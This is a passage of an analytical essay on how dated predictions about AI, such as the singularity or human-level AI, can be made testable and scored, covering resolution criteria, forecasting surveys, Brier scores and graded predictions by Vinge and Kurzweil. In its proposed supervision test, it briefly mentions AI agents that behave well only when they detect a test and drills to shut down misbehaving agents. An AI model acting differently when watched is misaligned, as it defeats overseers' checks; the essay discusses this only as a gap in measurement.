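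Over longer periods, the rate of progress depends on what people discover. Whether each doubling of AI ability comes faster than the last depends on how hard the next problems are, and people will find that out mostly by solving them. Kurzweil's curve likewise relies on future computing technologies, and he couldn't know that suitable ones existed. So Popper's argument is weak against a forecast for next year but much stronger against one for 2045, especially if that forecast claims to be dependable.

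Whether people can understand a future theory depends on its content, and in particular on whether somebody can find a simple way to explain it. To be certain that people in 2045 won't be able to follow AI's discoveries, Kurzweil would have to know something about those discoveries. He can still argue from the machines' speed and size that people probably won't be able to, but a large machine may discover something simple.

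### The same standard for sceptics

A person who says "AI will never do *X*" takes a bigger risk than one who says "AI will do *X* some day", because a single success refutes the sceptic. Anyone who said that a computer would never beat the world chess champion had been proved wrong by 1997. The sceptic's claim loses the advantage of being easy to refute when nobody can observe *X*.

"AI will never really understand" is usually hard to refute, because any success can be dismissed as not real understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but gives perfect answers in it by following written rules for handling the characters. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Armstrong and Sotala note that some versions of the argument supposedly make no checkable prediction, since an AI that behaved exactly like a human wouldn't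 count against them. Even if Searle is right, an AI that understood nothing in his sense could still outperform every scientist alive, so his argument is no reason to expect that people will keep pace.

Some sceptical results rule out less than they seem to. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the argument of Bruce Edmonds, who used mathematical theorems to show that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. The result still allows a program to beat every human in every situation that humans actually encounter, because most possible circumstances are ones that nobody will ever meet.

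"Humans will always adapt" has a different fault: it sets no time limit. If AI put a third of workers out of work for ten years, an optimist could say that adaptation takes twenty. Only extinction would clearly refute the claim. Pessimists often leave out the time limit too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing", according to Axios. He is probably right about what they were built for, but parliaments do regulate aircraft, which they weren't built to do either. To test either view, people would have to name a particular adjustment, such as passing a law on some new use of AI, and set a deadline for it.

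Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". This was a claim about the evidence in 2008, not a forecast, so it could still be right even if a singularity came next year. Marcus takes a greater risk by writing that if there ever is a moment that later generations call the singularity, it won't happen this decade. Together with his ten tasks, that comes close to a prediction that could turn out false.

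### Untestable claims and false claims

deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, argues that nobody has given clear criteria for the singularity, so nobody can ever declare a prediction of it incorrect. "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable," he writes. He is right about many of the predictions. But his title says that there is "no reason to believe" the event will or can happen, and the lack of a definition doesn't show that. People died of plague for centuries before anyone had a test for it.

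He also argues in his essay that there is too little evidence for runaway AI. The evidence can change, and companies and outside investigators now try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Their measurements are poor, but they are relevant to whether a runaway is likely, even while people disagree about what to call it.

A claim can also start out untestable and become testable later. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never be able to find out what stars are made of. Within thirty years, astronomers were identifying chemical elements from starlight. Whether an AI understands what it writes could also become testable, if researchers learn to read the workings of a model well enough and agree on what counts as understanding. But no one will ever be able to test the claim that AI has insights that have no effect on anything it does.

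Most dated claims are untestable because they leave key terms undefined. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 can't be tested until someone defines "unenhanced" and "follow". Kurzweil, or anyone who wants to bet against him, could define both in an afternoon.

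## Turning a claim into a question that can be scored

Two people who want to bet on whether humans will be unable to keep up with AI by 2035 need *resolution criteria*, rules written in advance for judging whether the answer is yes or no. One way to check the rules is the clairvoyant test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every test score and court ruling, but can't read anyone's mind, could answer it without asking what it means. The 2035 question fails as worded, because she would have to ask which humans, at what, with what help, and whether "by 2035" includes 2035.

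Expert surveys can fail the test too. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked researchers when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" as well. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants and clerks might do the work of most employees but cover only a small share of all professions.

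A question can also pass if it names a judge. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of a question on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, settles disputes by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The clairvoyant knows how they will vote, so she can answer. But forecasters then have to predict what three people will think as well as what AI will do.

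### Three questions about 2035

The claim about 2035 could become at least three questions. The numbers in them are choices, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

| | Performance | Supervision | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Diagnosing hospital patients from records and scans | AI agents that write and run company software | Mathematics |
| People | 50 specialists chosen by their professional bodies as among the best | Supervising staff at five large software companies | A team of specialists for each theorem |
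| Help allowed | Any AI tool on sale in 2035 | Any monitoring tool or automatic stop | Any AI tool during a year of study, none in the exam |
| Measure | Correct diagnoses in 2,000 cases, compared with AI working alone | How many of 200 secretly planted harmful actions each company stops in time | An exam on 20 important theorems that AI proved in 2034, with 20 altered versions of each to mark true or false |
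| Humans have fallen behind if | The specialists beat AI by less than one percentage point | Every company stops fewer than 180 | Teams score below 16 out of 20 on more than half of the theorems |
| Deadline | 31 December 2035 | 31 December 2035 | 31 December 2035 |
| Judge | Doctors who see later test results but not who made each diagnosis | Outside auditors with a list of the planted actions | A proof checker, for which altered versions are true |

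The performance question uses diagnosis because later tests often reveal who was right. Many jobs have no such check, so somebody has to grade the work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers graded AI's performance on text-based job tasks. It projects that by 2030 AI will do most such tasks to a "minimally sufficient" standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time. Experienced workers can judge whether work is good enough, but they may not recognise work that is much better than their own, which they would need to do to test a claim that humans have fallen behind.

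The specialists in this question can improve until 2035, as people trying to keep up would. Other definitions fix the human standard at one date. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares machines with "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". That makes the target clear, but a machine could pass it while the people of 2035, with better training and tools, still outperformed the machine.

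This question leaves out most of a doctor's work, such as examining patients and helping them decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects. Even if the answer is yes, doctors may still understand the diagnoses and be able to overrule them.

The supervision question requires all five companies to fail, because one careless company, like Knight Capital, wouldn't show that people *cannot* keep up. The auditors should run the same test in 2027, because if every company already stops fewer than 180 of the planted actions then, a yes in 2035 wouldn't show that anything had changed. The threshold of 180 is a compromise, since missing 20 harmful actions might be tolerable on a shopping website but not in a power grid. The question leaves out harm that builds up over years, faults that nobody thought to plant, and agents that behave well only when they detect a test.

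The understanding question relies on the fact that people who know why a theorem is true can often tell which changes would break it. Someone who has seen the drawing that explains why the first few odd numbers add up to a square can work out what happens if the sum starts at 3 instead of 1. One dot is missing from the corner, so the total is always one short of a square. A team that guessed whether each of 20 altered versions was true would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. The examiners would need a formal proof that each version is true or false.

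Some teams might understand a theorem and still fail because the altered versions are too hard. Trying the exam on theorems with human proofs would show what score teams normally get when they understand a theorem. The exam would still cover only 20 results that somebody had picked as important, so mathematicians could pass it while thousands of other results went unread.

All three questions can be scored only if somebody pays for the test. If nobody holds it, there will be no result, so the criteria should cover that case, for example by voiding the bet.

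### How definitions move the date

Most published forecasts are about performance, because that is the easiest sense of "keeping pace" to define. Even so, their dates range from 2027 to 2098.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Year with a 50% chance | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass | 2027 | October 2026 |
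| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2030 | October 2026 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of a panel agree that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
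| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 | December 2024 |

The early wording of the weaker Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, answer 90 per cent of a set of language puzzles correctly, match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

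The Turing test in the stronger question is harder. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, the test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and has judges who deliberately ask difficult questions. The system must also solve programming problems and show skill in robotics. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one. These dates are more than three years apart, although both questions are on the same platform and cover largely the same subject.

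The difficulty of a test can affect a forecast date more than the number of tests required. In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029. A month earlier, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, even though that question requires four tests instead of one.

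Definitions don't explain every difference between forecasts. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast when a commercially available AI would outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, as of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is in most respects less demanding than doing every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, yet the experts' date is eight years later than the AI Impacts survey's date for all tasks.

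The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), and the median year is later still, at about 2058. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two different questions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

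One reason may be that panel members had to predict one another's opinions, and experts may take years to agree that AI has passed a threshold. The two surveys also asked different people. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published papers at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only 10 per cent of those invited responded, and researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

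The 56-year gap between tasks and occupations comes from a single survey. It is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap of 69 years in the survey a year earlier, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

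Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including more physical work, or estimated when companies would automate jobs rather than when they could. Before the question about all occupations, they also considered four specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may have made full automation seem further away.

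The form of the question affects the answer, even when the definition is identical. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers put the event 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, because nobody knows which form is more accurate.

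How researchers combine the answers can matter just as much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The mean was later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pull up a mean.

With a looser definition, some people think the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers that defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In this small sample, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years.

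### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a probability forecast is the *Brier score*,

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the real probability is *q*, the average score is

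q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term is due to chance.

Luck can easily decide a comparison based on one event. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one person forecasts 70 per cent while another forecasts 20 per cent. The worse forecaster still gets the better score three times in ten. If they make the same forecasts for 20 unrelated events, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, the worse forecaster gets the better total score only about once in 200 times.

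The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, shows how a forecast's score depends on both the criteria and luck. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent. If Levent Alpöge's proof counts, the two forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.04 and 0.49, where lower is better. But he chose the direction of the work, so a judge has to decide whether AI solved the problem or helped a person to solve it. The experts who gave 30 per cent also thought it could well happen, so their worse score may partly reflect luck.

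Questions about AI are usually related. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, she may get a dozen of them wrong for the same reason. When each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, an average over 20 questions is about as informative as an average over three unrelated questions. She can reduce the problem by choosing questions from different fields with different deadlines.

A large set of questions can reveal patterns that a single question can't. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into more than 17,000 questions for AI models, and used an AI agent to filter out vague ones. When they asked GPT-5.4, a model from before the summer of 2026, whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per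 cent for answering no to every question.

GPT-5.4 also predicted dates that were 9.5 months too late on average. Some of that lateness may come from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions, because they asked for dates only for advances that had already happened. Even a good forecaster who spread her guesses over several years would look late if she were never scored on advances that took longer.

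Dated claims usually come from one person, who may make only a handful of them in a lifetime. Forecasting research has mostly been about how to combine many people's estimates, and less about individual skill, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, but *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models both write and resolve them. Such a system could help to score the people who make dated claims, if they agreed to answer the questions.

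### Evidence before the deadline

We can learn something about a forecast before its deadline. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives a 50 per cent chance that an event will happen by the end of 2030, which are roughly the dates of Jurkovic's "coin toss". If the chance is the same every year, it is 15.9 per cent a year, because the probability of four years without the event is then 0.841⁴, or one half. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, only two years are left, and the chance that it will happen by the deadline falls to 1 − 0.841², or 29 per cent.

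In general, let F(t) be the original probability that the event happens by time *t*. If it hasn't happened by then, the probability that it happens by a later deadline *T* is

(F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

A rising yearly chance makes the fall smaller, because less of the original probability belonged to the years that have passed.

| Chance in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, if it hasn't happened yet | By end of 2030, seen from end of 2026 | By end of 2030, if nothing has happened by end of 2028 |
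|---|---|---|
| 16%, 16%, 16%, 16% | 50% | 29% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 27% | 50% | 42% |
| 0%, 0%, 29%, 29% | 50% | 50% |

Many people who make dated claims expect the yearly chance of the event to rise, since they think AI has to reach some level of ability before the event becomes possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to expect this too, at least for a while. Their medians and quartiles imply a chance of about 1.7 per cent a year until 2039 and 2.6 per cent a year from then until 2050. If the chance is rising, two years without the event are only weak evidence against the forecast, and in the last row of the table they are no evidence at all.

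If an event has a constant 15.9 per cent chance of happening each year, the date by which it is 50 per cent likely to have happened is always four years away. An honest forecaster would therefore move that date a year later every year until the event happened. The median for Metaculus's weaker question behaved a little like this at first, as it was about 22 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away on 20 June 2026, when Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. By late October it was only ten months away. The median for the stronger question moved even more, from April 2030 in early 2025 to February 2033 in June 2026 and then back to November 2030. Forecasters must have changed their view of the yearly chance, unless different people were forecasting.

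On 26 October, the forecasts for the weaker question also gave a 25 per cent chance that the answer would be a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The answer can be a past date because the early rules use the date when somebody first publicly described the system, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may have thought that a suitable system already existed.

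When a forecast puts most of its probability in the final years, intermediate predictions can test it earlier. For example, the forecaster might say that if she is right about 2030, AI will reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028. Suppose this has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the main event is coming in 2029 or 2030, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. With the rising chance in the second row of the table, her forecast at the end of 2028 is 42 per cent. It rises to about 62 per cent if AI can do the projects by then, and falls to about 11 per cent if it can't. The result changes her forecast this much because she made the prediction in advance and it could easily have failed.

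The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made predictions of this kind in April and May 2026, when it forecast the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at three hours and six minutes. The experts had also given eight hours as a milestone for 2030. If the time horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach eight hours in under six months.

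This is weak evidence that the panel's longer forecasts may also be too late. AI does best on software tasks with automatic scoring, so an expert could be badly wrong about METR's test and still be right that automating most jobs will take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions closer to the disputed mechanism, including how AI affects AI research. The answers would be more direct evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

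### When AI passes the test and little changes

One objection to questions with clear answers is that they miss what people care about. AI may solve a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and have little effect on anyone's life. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general reasoning, to reach 96.5 per cent by the end of the year. Even a score that high would not settle whether humans could keep up with AI.

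Metaculus's stronger question has this problem too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that it is too strict because it requires robotics, so an AI that transformed science but lacked physical skills would fail. The article also argues that it is too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* showed a 76 per cent chance that the question is too weak, though very few people had bet, and they used play money. That market will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI, which is the kind of judgement the Metaculus question was meant to avoid.

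The opposite approach is to ask directly about what matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35 per cent chance and level 9 a 24 per cent chance. These forecasts are hard to score because two historians could agree on everything that had happened by 2040 and still choose different levels.

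It is better to use several measurable questions that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. For supervision, these could include the test with planted actions, the share of real incidents that companies discover before outsiders do, and the time it takes to shut down a misbehaving agent in an unannounced drill. If a company's staff failed the test but kept catching real incidents early, the test would probably be too artificial. If they passed but outsiders kept discovering real incidents first, the planted actions would probably be too easy to spot.

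The forecaster has to choose the indicators and the rule for combining them before the results are in. Otherwise she can pick whichever ones support her claim. An average is often a bad rule, since a company that did very well in the planted test but couldn't shut down its agents would get a respectable score despite having no control over them. It makes more sense to require a pass on every indicator when measuring supervision. An average may be fine for performance across many jobs, where doing badly at one doesn't undo success at another.

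## How earlier dated predictions turned out

Most people who have predicted human-level AI left no rules for scoring their predictions, so anyone who grades them now has to invent the rules. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala did this for 95 predictions that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The predictions came from a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk.

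Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a prediction that gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about superintelligence or about AI slightly less able than a human, because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

These rules can change a date by many years. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. His phrase "within thirty years" becomes 2023 if read as a deadline, but 2008 if read as a range starting in 1993. Armstrong had to decide how to read each phrase like that.

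Of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, which partly supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One suggested explanation is that a date this far ahead makes a researcher's work look important but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. The rest of the 95 predictions were scattered so widely that experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

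Few of the predictions could be marked right or wrong. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in the original data was 2030, so about half of the predictions are still open. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. People before and after 2000 named dates about equally far ahead, as the joke implies. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a shared belief in a date around 2030 could account for some of the clustering.

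### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They seem to have misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). One entry in that column, "expert authority", meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. They counted the 62 predictions with that label as expert and the other 33 as non-expert. Kurzweil and Good had predictions in both groups.

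Sotala (2016) accepted Grace's correction and said the mistake came from a misunderstanding about what the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
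| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Some of these groups are tiny, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups still look different, contrary to what the study had concluded. The difference doesn't show that anybody is good at predicting AI. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

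### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Another popular theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It goes back to Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, and for a talk in 1993 she compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for all of them, but Maes didn't keep the data.

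In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly turned Maes's observation into a law, which he named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point* states that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half met this condition, which is short of "most" even on his generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, so his date fits the law under Kelly's assumption but is 27 years too late if the target is his seventieth birthday.

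Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict that AI will arrive at about the time they expect to die. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* instead tests whether older people predict shorter waits for AI, as they would if people timed AI to save themselves. A 30-year-old might then put it fifty years away and a 60-year-old only twenty. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts adds that the law could still hold for mind uploading, since uploading would save a person from death directly and human-level AI might not. That is possible, but without Maes's data nobody can check the case that inspired the law.

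### Vinge's thirty years

The thirty years in Vinge's prediction ended in March 2023. Whether "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" existed by then depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

| Reading | What had to exist by March 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Technology with which somebody could have built a mind greater than any human's | False |
| Loose, counting assisted humans | A person and a computer who together outdo any unaided person | True, but arguably true in 1993 |
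| Loose, counting methods | Methods that would later produce such a mind if developed further | Open |

The strict reading is the fairest, because Vinge says elsewhere in the paper that greater-than-human intelligence itself, not just the means to create it, will arrive within thirty years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month the thirty years ended. Its factual knowledge was broader than any person's, but it made elementary mistakes and couldn't manage long projects. Nobody then knew how to build something that was better than people at thinking in general, so the prediction was wrong.

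Vinge allowed a looser reading of his prediction. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and one was an interface so close that the computer's user "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". But he also thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, the prediction had come true before he made it, so he deserves no credit for foresight.

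Vinge's defenders could use the third reading to say that the means existed in time, even if a company doesn't build a superhuman AI until 2028, as long as it uses larger versions of the models of 2023. By the same argument, the means existed in 1993, since researchers already had transistors and neural networks. The reading needs a limit on how much further development is allowed, and Vinge didn't give one.

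Vinge's outer limits of 2005 and 2030 have done better. The event didn't happen before 2005, and unless one accepts Musk's announcement that superintelligence is already here, about four years remain before the upper limit. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so Good's prediction did not come true.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong about the singularity, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of individual processors did flatten at about that time, but total computing power kept growing. To his credit, he described these signs in advance, which gave readers something to check long before 2023.

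### Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent

In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the predictions, or 86 per cent.

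Most of the predictions that Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" were late. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, but the one IBM was building was not due to start running until 2012. Kurzweil argues that his book made predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years.

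Some of Kurzweil's "correct" grades depend on how he defines his terms. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard by 2009. Laptops that year all had one, but he counts music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. This is reasonable, since the original passage was about devices that make calls and give directions. His claim that computers were "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" is less convincing, because he bases it on people clipping iPods to their blouses and carrying phones in their pockets.

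Other graders have been much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them separately. Armstrong organised a similar exercise for the 2019 predictions in 2020, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

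| Grader | Year predicted | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. This is probably right but untested, since nobody has scored other forecasters from 1999 in the same way. The volunteer graders may also have been wrong about some facts. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that graders tend not to know how widespread the newest technology is, and that Kurzweil tends to think it is more widespread than it is.

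The score has also become more impressive as people have repeated it. Kurzweil's 2010 figure of 86 per cent included predictions that came true late. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he said that "86% were correct, 78% were exactly to the year", and admitted that he had been wrong about self-driving cars. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, later quoted him as saying that "86% were correct to the year". Either he or the reporter had dropped the distinction between predictions that came true on time and those that came true late.

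### Partial credit, vague wording and easy predictions

The volunteers judged 12 per cent of the predictions for 2019 true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent impossible to decide, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. If only "true" earns credit, Kurzweil scores 12 per cent. If "weakly true" counts in full, he scores 24. If each step down the scale deducts a quarter of a mark, he scores 30. All three scores come from the same judgements, so a percentage means little unless the graders explain how they counted partial successes.

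A vague date also makes a prediction more likely to be marked true. In an example from *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the volunteers, a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" counts as false or weakly false, but "around 2018" counts as true or weakly true. The vaguer prediction gets a better mark partly because it is less informative. A hospital could have used either one to buy masks, but only "in 2018" would have given it a specific year to hire extra nurses, and that year would have been wrong.

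The volunteers also ignored how difficult each prediction was. Under their instructions, a prediction that people will breathe oxygen counts as true. This can inflate the score of a futurist who describes a whole society, because the description will include many things that hardly change. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one success out of two for predicting that local roads would change little.

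The number of predictions also depends on how the text is split. An earlier count by Kurzweil, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, found only 108 predictions in the same book, of which he judged 102 (94 per cent) entirely or essentially correct. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend. Someone who correctly foresees cheaper chips can make one correct prediction about chips, or a dozen about laptops, phones and supercomputers.

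### What 2029 will settle

Kurzweil's best-known open prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on it. They set detailed rules for the test, so the outcome can be judged, unlike that of most dated claims. Forecasters' median date for a similar test has recently been close to Kurzweil's.

His broader prediction for the same year could fail even if he wins the bet. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A program could win him the bet by typing and still be unable to repair a leaking pipe or calm a frightened child.

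In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but says that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". He has a point against a critic who expected no machine to pass the test for centuries, but it would still be better to report that he was four years out than to count the prediction as correct. Four years is a small error in a forecast made in 1999, but it would matter a lot to a government that had prepared for 2029.

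### Recent forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Newer forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group later graded its own predictions and found that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 its preliminary figure was 75 per cent.

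An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and two years and eight months at 75 per cent. If both figures measure progress since publication, the pace in the first half of 2026 must have been about 90 per cent of the forecast to raise the average that much. So progress was behind the *AI 2027* forecast by months so far, and the gap was growing more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

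The AI 2027 website also says that an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, "held up well". He may deserve the praise, but like Kurzweil's 86 per cent, it is a self-assessment, so it would be good to have an outsider grade both scenarios.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated AI progress on at least one test. Their median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, now several versions old, scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems. That set may be easier than others, but the score is more than twice the forecast. The panel also expected METR's time horizon to grow more slowly than it did. Anyone who remembers only the failed promises of AI enthusiasts will overlook forecasts that were too low.

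### Famous predictions are not a random sample

People who volunteer a date in public usually have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared the public predictions in its dataset with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents tended to give dates about ten years later. The comparison is rough, and in around half of the surveys the dates were much the same as those in the public statements.

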